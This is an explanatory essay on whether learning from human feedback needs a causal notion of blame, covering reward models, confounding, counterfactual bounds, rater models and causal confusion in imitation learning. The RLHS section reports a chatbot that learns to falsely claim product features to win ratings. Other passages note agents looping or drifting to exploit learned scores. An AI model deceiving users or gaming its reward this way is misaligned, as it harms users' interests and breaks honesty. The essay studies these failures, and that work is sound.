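# Does Learning from Human Feedback Need a Causal Notion of Blame?

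## Training on approval, and three things "blame" can mean

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgements of what the systems do. It suits tasks for which nobody can write down a rule for success, such as giving helpful advice. Developers first collect approval, which here means ratings, choices between two answers, or any other human judgement usable as a training signal. They then fit a reward model, which scores any behaviour by how much people would probably like it. Finally, they train the system to behave in ways that score well. Researchers call this system the policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions or responses.

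The method became widely known with the release of ChatGPT in 2022. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) describes it as one of three kinds of training that now follow a language model's initial training on text. The other two are imitating good answers and practicing on problems whose answers a computer can check.

People often think about causes when they judge an action. They blame an operator for an outage because they think the operator's decision caused it, or that a better decision would have prevented it. The training procedure has no notion of cause. A reward model only has to predict approval, and anything that regularly accompanies approval helps it do that. Whether that is a defect depends on what "blame" means. Blaming an action for a bad result can mean that such results tend to accompany the action, that the action makes them more likely, or that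 this particular result would not have happened without it. Each of these claims can be true while the others are false, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

### From comparisons to behaviour

In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games by asking people to choose between pairs of short stretches of play. Developers of language models do much the same with pairs of answers to one prompt. To turn the choices into scores, they use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The Bradley-Terry model gives each response a number r and sets the probability that a person prefers response A to response B at

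P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Equal scores give each side a 50% chance of winning the comparison. A lead of 1 raises the leader's chance to 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding ten to every score would not change any prediction.

The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number for a prompt and a response. For each comparison in the data, training tries to reduce the loss

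−log P(chosen response over rejected response).

The loss is 0.31 if the chosen response scores 1 point higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores 1 point lower. Training adjusts the model's parameters in many small steps to raise the scores of chosen responses above those of rejected ones. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose training method became the standard, used about 33,000 prompts for this step, according to Lambert. The loss depends on which response a person chose, but not on why. A feature of the response affects the loss only insofar as it helps predict that choice.

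The policy then generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers also subtract a penalty, to stop the policy from drifting into strange text that merely happens to score well. The policy therefore maximises

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model),

where x is the prompt, y is the response, and KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the model it started as. This objective has an exact solution, which *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) states: each response's new probability is its starting probability times exp(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. The number β thus controls how much the scores count. With β at 0.1, a response that leads another by only 0.5 becomes about 150 times as likely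 relative to it as before.

The Bradley-Terry model can represent only preferences that fit on a single scale, and *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) gives this as a reason for alternatives. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores will match those preferences. Another weakness is more relevant to causes. Developers fit the reward model to comparisons but then use it to train an agent, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that this mismatch may produce poor policies. Scores that correctly predict people's choices among the behaviours in the data can mislead once a policy is trained to maximise them. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimisation, train the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model, but they optimise the same objective.

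### What caused the approval, and what caused the outcome

Two questions about causes are easy to confuse here. One is which feature of a response caused people to approve of it. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) treat this question like a medical trial in which the prompt and the two responses are the treatment and the rater's choice is the outcome. They ask how the choice would change if a developer altered one characteristic of a response, such as its conciseness, and left the rest alone. Ordinary data may not reveal this. In one of their examples, medical experts ask about niche topics, receive answers full of jargon, and also like detailed answers. Jargon and approval are then correlated partly because of who is asking, and separating the effect of the jargon from the effect of the asker requires assumptions about how the data were produced.

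The other question is whether the response caused the outcome that people approved or disapproved of. Suppose a patient follows a chatbot's advice, recovers, and gives the advice five stars. The patient gave that rating because they were pleased to have recovered, but they might have recovered without the advice. A reward model could capture the reason for the rating perfectly and still score useless advice highly. Conversely, an engineer may know from careful tests that a repair works but not know whether reviewers liked the repair or the polite report that came with it.

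The example below concerns outcomes. It sets aside the cause of approval by assuming that reviewers care only about whether the fault cleared.

### A server log

A server operator responds to each alert by either escalating it to an engineer or restarting the service. Half the faults are severe. The operator can see how severe a fault is, but the log does not record it. The operator escalates 90% of severe faults and 10% of mild ones. Escalating succeeds in 50% of severe cases and 95% of mild ones, while restarting succeeds in 30% and 90%. Over 2,000 alerts, these invented figures produce the following results.

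| Fault | Action | Alerts | Cleared | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | Escalate | 900 | 450 | 50% |
| Severe | Restart | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| Mild | Escalate | 100 | 95 | 95% |
| Mild | Restart | 900 | 810 | 90% |
| All | Escalate | 1,000 | 545 | 54.5% |
| All | Restart | 1,000 | 840 | 84% |

The log contains only the last two rows, where escalation looks much worse. This is correct as a statement of association, because anyone who learns only that the operator escalated an alert should become less confident that the fault cleared.

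Suppose a company trains a policy on this log. Reviewers compare pairs of tickets, one escalated and one restarted. They prefer the ticket whose fault cleared, and toss a coin if both or neither did. They choose the restarted ticket about 65% of the time, so a reward model whose only input is the action scores restarting 0.61 higher than escalating. If the policy starts out choosing each action half the time, and β is 0.1, it restarts in more than 99% of cases after training. The reward model predicts the reviewers' choices as well as anyone could from the log, but the new policy clears only about 60% of faults, whereas the operator cleared 69%.

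But the escalated alerts were mostly severe. Severity is a confounder, a factor that influences both the action and the result and so makes them vary together. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a doctor who prescribes an expensive treatment to the sickest patients and a cheap one to the healthiest. Even if the two treatments work equally well, the patients who receive the expensive one will be in worse health.

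Confounding can also make an action look better than it is. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which 74% of patients who take a drug survive, compared with 32% of those who don't. Yet if everyone took the drug, only 25% would survive, compared with 40% if nobody took it. Doctors prescribe the drug mainly for a symptom that appears only in people with a natural resistance to the disease, and those people tend to survive.

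### Setting the action from outside

Researchers often describe such situations with a structural causal model, a set of equations that state how each variable comes about from its causes and from chance. Bareinboim and colleagues define it by four ingredients: background variables that the model does not explain, the variables that it does explain, a function that produces each of the latter, and a probability distribution over the background variables. The server example needs three equations:

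- severity ← chance (severe half the time)
- action ← severity, and chance variation in the operator's choices
- result ← severity, action, and everything else about the fault

An intervention replaces one equation with a fixed value and leaves the others as they are. The notation do(escalate) means that someone sets the action to "escalate" for every alert, whatever its severity. The operator's habits then no longer matter, and severe faults make up half of the escalated alerts, as they do of all alerts. In the log they make up 90%. That is the whole difference between the two calculations:

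- P(cleared | escalate) = 0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 95% = 54.5%
- P(cleared | do(escalate)) = 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 95% = 72.5%

The same change lowers the figure for restarting from 84% to 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 90% = 60%. Escalation is better by 12.5 percentage points under intervention, although it was worse by almost 30 by association.

A company could obtain the interventional figures in two ways. It could run a randomised trial, choosing each action by coin flip so that severity no longer influences the choice. Or it could start recording severity, compare the actions separately within severe and mild faults, and average the two comparisons with equal weights. Statisticians call this adjusting for the confounder. Adjustment is cheaper than a trial but requires more knowledge, because it gives the right answer here only if nothing besides severity influences both the choice and the result. If the operator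 also reacts to something unrecorded, adjustment can leave some of the bias. Kaddour and colleagues point out that when a hidden confounder makes an effect impossible to identify, no amount of data will isolate it.

### One failed repair

In one ticket, the fault was severe, the operator escalated it, the engineer failed to fix it, and the service stayed down. The operator's manager wants to know whether the decision to escalate was to blame.

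A natural way to answer is the but-for test from law, under which an action caused an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. This is a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened in this same case had the action been different, so it needs a definite alternative. Dawid, Musio and Murtas (2017), in *The Probability of Causation*, note that someone who had not taken two aspirins might have taken three, or gone to bed with a wet towel around her head. In the server case, the alternative to escalating is a restart. If the alternative were to do nothing, escalation could hardly be to blame, because the fault would presumably have persisted.

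An outcome can also have many but-for causes. The software bug behind the fault passes the but-for test, just as a bad decision might. In other cases, the test finds too few causes. If two errors occur and each is enough to crash a server, removing only one would not prevent the crash, so neither passes. Formal definitions of actual causes and of degrees of blame are meant to deal with such cases.

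With a complete structural causal model, the manager could compute the answer in three steps, which Kaddour and colleagues list as abduction, action and prediction. Abduction uses what happened to narrow down the background variables, in this case to severe faults that an engineer cannot fix. Action sets the choice to "restart". Prediction runs the equations again to get the result. But the manager does not have the equations and has, at best, success rates.

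Suppose these rates are exact because they come from an enormous randomised trial that recorded severity. Engineers clear 50% of severe faults and restarts clear 30%. Every fault has two properties, whether an engineer would clear it and whether a restart would. The trial shows only one of them for each fault, because nobody can treat the same fault both ways from the same starting point. Let x be the number of faults, out of 100 severe ones, that an engineer would fail to clear but a restart would clear.

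| | Restart would work | Restart would fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer succeeds | 30 − x | 20 + x | 50 |
| Engineer fails | x | 50 − x | 50 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The trial determines the totals but not x. No cell can be negative, so x lies between 0 and 30. The manager's ticket is one of the 50 in the "engineer fails" row, so the chance that a restart would have worked is x/50, which can be anything from 0 to 60%.

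Both extremes are possible. If engineers begin by restarting the service, they fix everything a restart would fix and some harder faults too, so x is 0 and escalation is never to blame for a failure. If they look for bugs in the code and never restart, and 30 of every 100 severe faults are transient memory problems that only a restart fixes, then x is 30, and a restart would have worked in 60% of the failed escalations. A trial would produce the same success rates on both servers, however many alerts it covered.

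Dawid and colleagues derive bounds of this kind from a similar table. In their example, 30% of people who take aspirin for a headache recover, compared with 12% of those who don't. Ann took aspirin and recovered, and the chance that she would still have had her headache without it is between 60% and 100%. Tian and Pearl (2013) prove in *Probabilities of Causation* that such bounds are the tightest possible without further assumptions. Bareinboim and colleagues show that for almost all structural causal models, in a precise mathematical sense, complete knowledge of associations leaves some questions about interventions unanswered, and complete knowledge of interventions leaves some counterfactual questions unanswered.

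### What recording severity changes

Adding severity to the log removes the mistake about which action works better, but it helps only partly with the single ticket.

Suppose the company has run a trial, but neither the trial nor the log records severity. The manager knows from the trial that restarting would clear 60% of all faults, or 1,200 of the 2,000. The log contains 840 successful restarts, so a restart would also have cleared 360 of the escalated alerts. Engineers failed on 455 alerts. A restart would have cleared at most 360 of these, or 79%, and possibly none. Once severity is recorded, the upper limit for a severe fault falls to 60%, because 90 of the 360 alerts are mild. Kuroki (2012), in *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"*, derives narrower bounds like these from covariates, which are background characteristics such as severity.

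The company may be able to help further by logging more detail, such as what engineers did at each step. But *Bounding Causes of Effects with Mediators* (2019) finds that the improvement from such intermediate data can be modest even under ideal conditions.

The bounds can be narrow. Tian and Pearl invent a lawsuit over a drug that raises the death rate in a trial only slightly, from 14 to 16 per thousand. Among patients who choose for themselves, 2 per thousand die with the drug and 28 per thousand without it. Half of these patients avoid the drug, so those who avoid it and die make up 14 per thousand of the whole population. That equals the trial's death rate without the drug, so nobody who chose the drug would have died without it. The probability that the drug caused the death of someone who chose it and died is therefore 100%, compared with an estimate of 12.5% from the trial alone.

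Knowledge of the mechanism can also settle the value of x. If the manager knows that engineers always try a restart first, x must be 0 and the operator is not to blame. Tian and Pearl call this kind of assumption monotonicity, meaning that changing the action in a given direction can move the outcome only one way. The manager has to base it on an understanding of how engineers work, because the success rates are equally consistent with both servers.

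This uncertainty doesn't matter for deciding what to do about the next alert. Ann, too, can decide whether to take an aspirin from the recovery rates alone, which Dawid and colleagues call "fully adequate guidance" for her. Training on approval doesn't need the uncertainty resolved either, because it averages over many judgements. If a coin flip had chosen the actions in the server log, the reviewers' comparisons would have favoured the escalated ticket 56% of the time, and the reward model would have learned to score escalation higher. Some reviewers would have marked down a failed escalation even though restarting would have done no better. Their verdict on that ticket would be unfair, but the ranking of the two actions would still be correct.

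The averages are not enough if people care about the counterfactual itself. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, describe a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Another cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Under either treatment 80% survive, so a reward that depends only on survival has the same average for both. But only the second kills some patients who would have lived without it. Richens and colleagues argue that doctors systematically prefer the first.

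## What people's approval records: results, decisions and responsibility

The reviewers of the server log looked only at whether a fault cleared. A more experienced reviewer might ask whether the operator chose the right action for that kind of fault. That requires knowing what each action tends to achieve, so the label reflects some of the reviewer's causal knowledge. A learner that copies the label can benefit from that knowledge without having causal knowledge of its own. How much it benefits depends on what people judge when they approve.

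### Two models of a rater

To learn from comparisons between two segments (short stretches of behaviour), researchers need a preference model, a formula for how raters choose. The most common model scores each segment by its partial return, which is the sum of its rewards, and uses these scores in the Bradley-Terry formula. Each reward is the value of one step by the rater's own standards.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge how far the choices in a segment fell short of the best available. Let V(s) be the total reward an agent in situation s can expect if it acts as well as possible from then on. Let Q(s, a) be the total it can expect if it first takes action a and then acts as well as possible. The regret of a choice is

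regret = V(s) − Q(s, a),

and the regret of a segment is the sum over its choices. The best action has a regret of 0, and any worse action has a positive regret. In this model the score in the Bradley-Terry formula is the regret with a minus sign, so raters tend to prefer the segment with less of it.

Knox and colleagues illustrate the difference with a task in which an agent loses one point for every step until it reaches a goal. They compare two segments of two steps, one made up entirely of mistakes and the other entirely of optimal moves. Both have a return of −2, so the partial-return model predicts that raters are equally likely to choose either. The regret model separates them. If the goal is ten steps away, an agent that takes two steps in the wrong direction has lost 2 points and needs another 12 steps, so it will lose 14 points instead of 10, and its regret is 4. An agent that takes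 two steps towards the goal will lose 2 + 8 = 10 points, and its regret is 0. The regret model therefore predicts that raters will choose the optimal segment 98% of the time.

Regret also separates a poor choice from bad luck. In another of their examples, an agent can take a safe action worth 0 or a gamble with equal chances of winning 11 and losing 10. The gamble is worth 0.5 on average, so its regret is 0 whether the agent wins or loses, and the safe action has a regret of 0.5. A rater who goes by return prefers a won gamble to the safe action and the safe action to a lost gamble. That rater would give the same ranking if the prize were only 9, although gambling would then be a mistake. Knox and colleagues conclude that if raters go by return and never waver, even an infinite number of comparisons may not reveal which action is better. Comparisons by regret do reveal it. (Wavering helps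 the partial-return model, because how often people waver indicates how far apart two rewards are.)

*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes human feedback as counterfactual because people giving it compare an action with imagined alternatives. But V and Q are averages over chance, so calculating regret only requires knowing what each action brings about on average. Regret therefore doesn't answer the manager's question about the failed repair. Escalating clears 50% of severe faults and restarting clears 30%, so the operator's regret for escalating was 0, but the chance that a restart would have fixed that fault can be anything from 0 to 60%.

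Even so, regret labels would have solved the problem with the server log. Restarting has a regret of 20 percentage points for a severe fault and 5 for a mild one, while escalating has none for either. A reviewer who judged by regret and made no mistakes would therefore choose the escalated ticket in every comparison. The reward model would learn to favour escalation even without data on how severe each fault was, because the reviewer had already taken severity into account. But the reviewer would need to recognise severe faults and know at least roughly how well each action works on them.

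### What people preferred in a delivery game

To find out which model fits real raters better, Knox and colleagues taught people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to steer a delivery van around a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and each move usually cost $1 or $2 depending on the road surface. Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short drives. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

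Researchers measured how well each model fit people's choices, using the same loss that developers use to train reward models. Giving each option a 50% probability yields a loss of 0.69. The partial-return model had a loss of 0.62 and the regret model 0.57, which means that the partial-return model gave the choices people actually made a typical probability of 54%, and the regret model 57%. The gap is modest, but with small training sets, rewards learned under the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often. With large training sets, rewards learned under either model always did.

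The study shows that people consider where the van ends up after a segment, as well as the rewards within it. Because the game involved no chance, the study can't show whether people forgive bad luck. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, depending on how researchers train and question them.

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* by changing the question people were asked about a game without chance. Nine people answered each version. Asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" moved answers significantly towards partial return. Asking which path reflected "better decision-making" moved them only slightly towards regret, and the change was not statistically significant. People already tended to judge by regret without prompting, which may have left little room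 for a larger shift.

The researchers then added tunnels that sent the van to a random exit, and tested ten people per wording. The question about decision-making again had no significant effect. Another question was meant to make people count where the van happened to end up, but it significantly moved their answers towards regret instead. These groups are too small to show whether raters separate decisions from luck when nobody asks them to.

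### A learned score may already be a forecast

Developers usually assume that raters judge by partial return. If raters actually judge by regret, the number developers learn for each step estimates the step's advantage, not its reward. Advantage is regret with a minus sign. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) finds that this mistake often does little harm. The best action in any situation has an advantage of 0, and all others have less. A policy therefore gets the highest possible total, 0, by always taking the best action, so using exact advantages as rewards leads to the same behaviour as using the true rewards.

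Estimated scores are less safe, because comparing segments of equal length determines only the differences between scores. If the scores are all slightly too high, an agent can gain points by going round in circles and will never finish. If they are too low, it will end the task as soon as possible, even when it should carry on. Knox and colleagues compared this use of the scores with simply taking the highest-scoring action at each step. Performance differed in 75 of 1,080 simulated runs, and in 73 of those they had correctly predicted the direction of the difference from the scores of such loops.

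Developers usually treat each response as a single step when they train a language model, so the same code works under either interpretation. V, the expected value before an answer is given, is the same for two answers to one prompt, so it cancels out when they are compared. That leaves the difference in Q, the value of what the rater expects each answer to lead to. A reward model for a chatbot may therefore already reproduce people's forecasts of the effects of the chatbot's answers.

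Such forecasts depend on what raters believe about the system. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one away from it. The cliff road is better only for a car that drives perfectly. Under the regret model, raters assume the car will drive as well as possible from then on. The paper's model instead uses the driving each rater expects from the car.

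In one experiment, people compared pairs of videos of a simulated car driving legally, fast in one and cautiously in the other. Beforehand, one group watched the car drive well, another watched it crash, and a third watched neither. The final analysis included 46 people per group and only the answers they were extremely confident about. Those who had seen the crash favoured cautious driving more than those who had seen good driving. The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the third.

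Raters' wrong beliefs about an agent's abilities can also produce worse policies. In a simulated grid with cliffs, Dandekar and colleagues made an agent choose at random half the time. Labels based on perfect control led to an average return of −8.45, compared with −7.36 for labels based on the correct amount of randomness. The researchers suggest showing raters typical examples of the current policy's behaviour before asking for preferences. *SP3O* (2026) proposes a model that requires raters to understand only what would happen under the policy they are evaluating, whereas regret requires them to understand what would happen under the best possible policy.

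### Feedback before and after the result

Forecasts are especially unreliable when the system under evaluation supplies the information behind them. A shopper who rates a chatbot at the end of a conversation is partly rating the purchase the chatbot has led them to expect. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, distinguish two ways of valuing such a conversation:

- foresight value = the user's average utility, given what the user believes about the world after the conversation
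- hindsight value = the user's average utility, given what a separate model of the world predicts

The chatbot can raise the foresight value by changing the user's beliefs, but it can't raise the hindsight value this way because the world model makes its predictions without access to the chatbot's answer.

In the shopping task, utility is 0 if the user buys nothing and −1 if the product lacks a feature the user needs. If the product is suitable, utility is the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution, and the chatbot falsely claims that a certain model has it. If the shopper is 90% sure the claim is true and thinks the price is the lowest available, the foresight value of buying is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8, but the actual utility will be −1. Training on ratings given before the shopper learns that the claim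 is false rewards the chatbot for making it.

In RLHS (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), a language model simulates what happens after the user's decision, and the evaluator sees the simulated outcome before giving feedback. Liang and colleagues used a large language model in place of human evaluators and collected 10,000 training comparisons for each of three tasks: shopping, choosing restaurants and choosing courses. The table below gives the results for one small chatbot, Llama-2-7B, on the shopping task. Both measures run from −1 to 1.

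| Feedback used in training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After an outcome simulated by a larger model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After an outcome simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

The chatbot trained on immediate feedback left its simulated users almost perfectly satisfied but worse off than if they had bought nothing. Even a weak simulator prevented most of this harm.

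Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of another model, Llama-3-8B, with 200 people in ten shopping scenarios. Half used a version trained on immediate feedback, and half used one trained with RLHS. Everyone rated the service from 1 to 5 before and after learning how any purchase had turned out.

| | Immediate feedback | RLHS |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the result | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
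| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate (based on returned purchases) | 64% | 23% |

Before the result was known, people could hardly tell the two versions apart, so ratings collected then would have given a developer no reason to prefer the honest one.

### When results mislead

The shopping task suits feedback given in hindsight. A television's resolution is fixed before the shopper buys it, and the chatbot has the full list of features. If the chatbot falsely claims that the television has 8K resolution, learning the result exposes the error, and luck has little effect on the feedback. The outcome of a repair or a medical treatment, however, depends partly on chance, and people often blame the decision-maker for bad luck.

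In a 1988 study of what psychologists call outcome bias, Jonathan Baron and John Hershey asked people to rate decisions, including medical ones, and told them how each had turned out. People rated the same decision as worse when the result was bad, even though they knew everything the decision-maker had known.

Weaker evidence comes from a fictional game show in which two contestants try to lift a box together. Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues report in *Language models assign responsibility based on actual rather than counterfactual contributions* that people gave smaller bonuses to contestants who had failed. People may have been reacting to more than the result, however, because a team fails only if it pulls too weakly for its box.

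Whether outcome bias harms training depends on how the cases arose. Suppose reviewers of the server tickets rate each decision by its regret and add a bonus of b if the fault cleared. In a randomised trial, escalation gets the higher average rating however large b is, because it has zero regret and clears more faults.

In the original log, however, the restarted tickets were mostly mild faults, so restarting had an average regret of 0.065 and cleared 84% of faults, compared with 54.5% for escalation. The bonus therefore favours restarting by 0.295 × b. Once b exceeds 0.22, this outweighs the difference in regret, and restarting gets the higher rating. Reviewers who care mainly about the quality of decisions would still teach the policy the wrong action if they gave results this much weight.

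Hindsight therefore corrects beliefs that the system has distorted, but it doesn't remove confounding. The reviewers in the first version of the server example saw the result of every ticket, and they still trained the policy to restart.

### Force, effort and making a difference

People who assign credit and blame often consider more than the decision and its result. In the lifting game, each contestant has a strength from 1 to 10 and uses some fraction of it, called effort. Strength times effort gives force, and the team lifts the box if its combined force is at least the box's weight. Xiang and colleagues use the game to compare several accounts of responsibility:

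- Force: contestants deserve credit for how much they lifted.
- Effort: they deserve credit for how hard they tried.
- Difference made: their responsibility depends on how likely they would have been to change the result with a different effort.

In one scenario the box weighs 5 and both contestants have a strength of 5. Contestant A uses 20% of that strength and contestant B uses 60%, so their combined force is 1 + 3 = 4 and they fail. To measure the difference each could have made, Xiang and colleagues consider every higher level of effort, in steps of one percentage point, and treat them all as equally likely. A needed at least 40% effort for the pair to succeed, and 76% of A's higher levels meet that threshold. B needed at least 80%, and 53% of B's higher levels meet it. A is therefore more to blame by this measure, as well as by force and by effort.

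In other scenarios, the accounts predict different judgements. When two contestants produced the same force, people gave more credit to the weaker one, who had tried harder, and more blame to the stronger one, who had held back. An average of effort and the difference that both contestants could have made best matched people's judgements of responsibility, with correlations of 0.92 after failures and 0.90 after successes. Effort alone best explained the bonuses people gave, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.97.

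Xiang and colleagues gave the same scenarios to three OpenAI models from 2024 (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4). Force best explained the models' answers. GPT-4's judgments correlated strongly with people's when assigning credit for successes (0.90), but much less when assigning blame for failures (0.46). Newer models may judge differently. The result matters for training because developers often replace human raters with language models, as Liang and colleagues did. A policy trained on such labels would learn the language model's way of assigning responsibility, which may resemble people's for successes but diverge from it for failures.

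People's judgements aren't ideal training signals either. Giving a person extra credit for effort can encourage them to try harder next time. If raters do the same for a chatbot, it may learn to produce answers that look laborious, whether or not they are more useful.

### What a copy of these labels inherits

In the lifting game, the two contestants' strengths, their efforts and the weight of the box are all known, and these five numbers determine what would have happened if a contestant had tried harder. With enough human judgements, a reward model could learn to predict blame from them, including the part that depends on the difference each contestant could have made. The model would not have to represent what could have happened instead, because the people who supplied the labels had already considered it.

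This works less well for the server. Reviewers can teach the learner that escalation is better for severe faults, but they don't know whether a restart would have fixed a particular fault. They can only guess in such cases, and a learner trained on their verdicts will copy their guesses. The labels also reflect what the reviewers knew at the time. If engineers improve the restart procedure until it clears 80% of severe faults, the old labels will still train the learner to escalate until someone replaces them.

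The lifting game shows how a learner that copies people's judgements can fail when the rules change. Suppose the producers add a pulley that doubles B's force, and the same two contestants, making the same efforts, try to lift a box that weighs 8. Their combined force is 1 + 6 = 7. By the same calculation as before, A would have had a 76% chance of changing the result by trying harder, and B a 78% chance. People who knew about the pulley could take it into account. A learner that had only copied judgements from the old game would treat the team as 4 short of the weight. It would give A about a 1% chance of changing the result and B none, although a little more effort from either would have been enough to lift the box.

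## Causal confusion: from copying actions to learning rewards

Copied judgements failed with the pulley because it changed the rules of the game. A learner can also fail under unchanged rules, because its own behaviour changes the situations it meets. Researchers first described this problem in imitation learning, which trains a policy on recordings of an expert instead of on ratings. In the simplest form, behavioural cloning, the policy learns to predict what the expert did at each moment from what the expert saw.

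### The brake light

The standard example comes from de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine's *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019). Two policies learn to drive from the same recordings. One receives a camera image that includes the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other receives the same image with the dashboard masked. Both predict the driver's actions well, but only the second drives well on the road, because the first has learned to brake when the light is on.

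Drivers usually keep doing what they were doing a moment before. Suppose a driver brakes for 50 frames of video in a row, and the light lags one frame behind the brake. The rule "brake if the light is on" is right in 49 of those frames. It is wrong only in the first, when the driver reacts to a pedestrian, and again just after the driver releases the brake. Such frames are rare, so the rule has a low training error. Once the policy is driving, however, it brakes only if the light is on, and only its own braking can turn the light on, so it never starts braking.

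The confounder is what the driver saw and did a moment earlier. It influences both the light and the driver's next action, so the two are correlated although the light has no effect on the driver. If someone switched the light on at random, the driver would brake no more often than before. De Haan and colleagues conclude that a robust policy has to model what the expert would do if someone intervened to set the observation, p(action | do(observation)), and not just p(action | observation).

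In ordinary prediction tasks this makes little difference, because the test data come from the same source as the training data. But when a policy acts in place of the expert, its own actions affect what it observes next, and correlations that depended on the expert's habits can disappear. Extra information can therefore make behaviour worse, because each new input is another correlate the policy can learn to rely on.

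### When more information made policies worse

To test this, de Haan and colleagues trained pairs of policies on five tasks: getting a weak car up a hill, making a one-legged robot hop, and playing three Atari games. Both learned from the same demonstrations, but one also received the expert's previous action, which in the Atari games was a small number printed on the screen. Both policies predicted held-out expert actions almost perfectly. But the policy that saw the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the other, or never matched it. In Pong, it played worse even though it predicted the expert's actions better.

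The researchers had added that number themselves. For a more natural case, they reproduce results from Wang and colleagues, who trained policies to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V with and without the car's recent path as an input.

| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
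| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

A developer who compared only prediction errors would have chosen the policy that drove about half as far and crashed about twice as often.

In both cases the policy could work out the previous action and repeat it. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, call this the copycat problem and suspect that it explains many reported cases of causal confusion. They tested for it in six simulated robots whose policies saw the last two observations. If a policy copies itself, its next action should be easier to predict from its own earlier actions than the expert's next action is from the expert's. This held for all six robots. For the humanoid, the prediction error was 0.69 for the expert and 0.02 for the imitating policy. Some policies trained to imitate a running robot never moved from the resting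 position.

Their remedy trains a second network to recover the previous action from the policy's internal representation, and trains the policy to make this as hard as possible. Removing everything about the previous action would go too far, because the previous action helps predict the current one. The second network therefore also receives the current action, so the policy is pushed to remove only the information about the previous action that the current action does not contain.

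### Choosing among causal graphs

De Haan and colleagues proposed a more general solution, which does not require knowing the misleading input in advance. Each of a policy's n inputs may or may not be a cause of the expert's action, so there are 2ⁿ possible causal graphs. Training a separate policy for each would take too long, so they train a single network. At every training step they draw a random list of inputs to keep, blank out the rest, and give the network both the remaining inputs and the list. The network learns to predict the expert's action as well as it can from those inputs, and so contains one policy for every graph.

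The demonstrations cannot show which of these policies to use, because a policy that relies on the brake light fits them as well as one that ignores it. Choosing takes an experiment, and the researchers tried two kinds:

- **Trial runs.** The system acts under many different graphs and records the total reward of each run. A linear regression then estimates how much each input helps or hurts, and later runs favour the graphs with helpful inputs.
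- **Expert queries.** The system finds situations in which the policies disagree most and asks the expert what to do there. It keeps the graph whose policy agrees best with the answers.

On the car and the hopping robot, both methods identified the true causes. Tens of trial runs closed most of the performance gap with the policy that had never seen the previous action. A rival method that also learns by acting needed about 1,500 runs on the hopping robot. The Atari games were harder because a single pixel is not a meaningful cause, so the researchers first compressed each image into 30 or 50 numbers meant to describe separate aspects of the scene. Trial runs then restored performance in Pong and one other game, but expert queries did not help.

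Thirty inputs allow about a billion possible causal graphs. The regression handles this by assuming that each input contributes independently, which works only if causes and correlates are in different inputs. When the researchers mixed the inputs of the car task, the average reward after expert queries fell from −140 to −165. They also tested the method only on problems they had built for that purpose.

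### A causal problem or too little data?

In *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) reject the causal diagnosis. The server log was misleading because it left out severity, but in the 2019 experiments the policy could see everything that influenced the expert. So p(action | observation) and p(action | do(observation)) are equal, and with unlimited demonstrations of every possible situation, behavioural cloning would learn to ignore the brake light. Spencer and colleagues attribute the failure to covariate shift, a difference between the inputs a system meets in training and in use, combined with limited data or a network that cannot represent the expert's policy.

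Small errors can grow because a policy's actions affect which situations it faces next. If a policy is wrong 1% of the time in situations the expert visited, its first mistake can take it somewhere the expert never went, where it has not learned how to recover. In the worst case, behavioural cloning makes T²ε mistakes over T steps, where ε is the error rate. Over 100 steps, that is 100 mistakes, or one at every step. DAgger lets the policy act and has the expert label the situations it reaches, which lowers the bound to Tε, or one mistake in this example.

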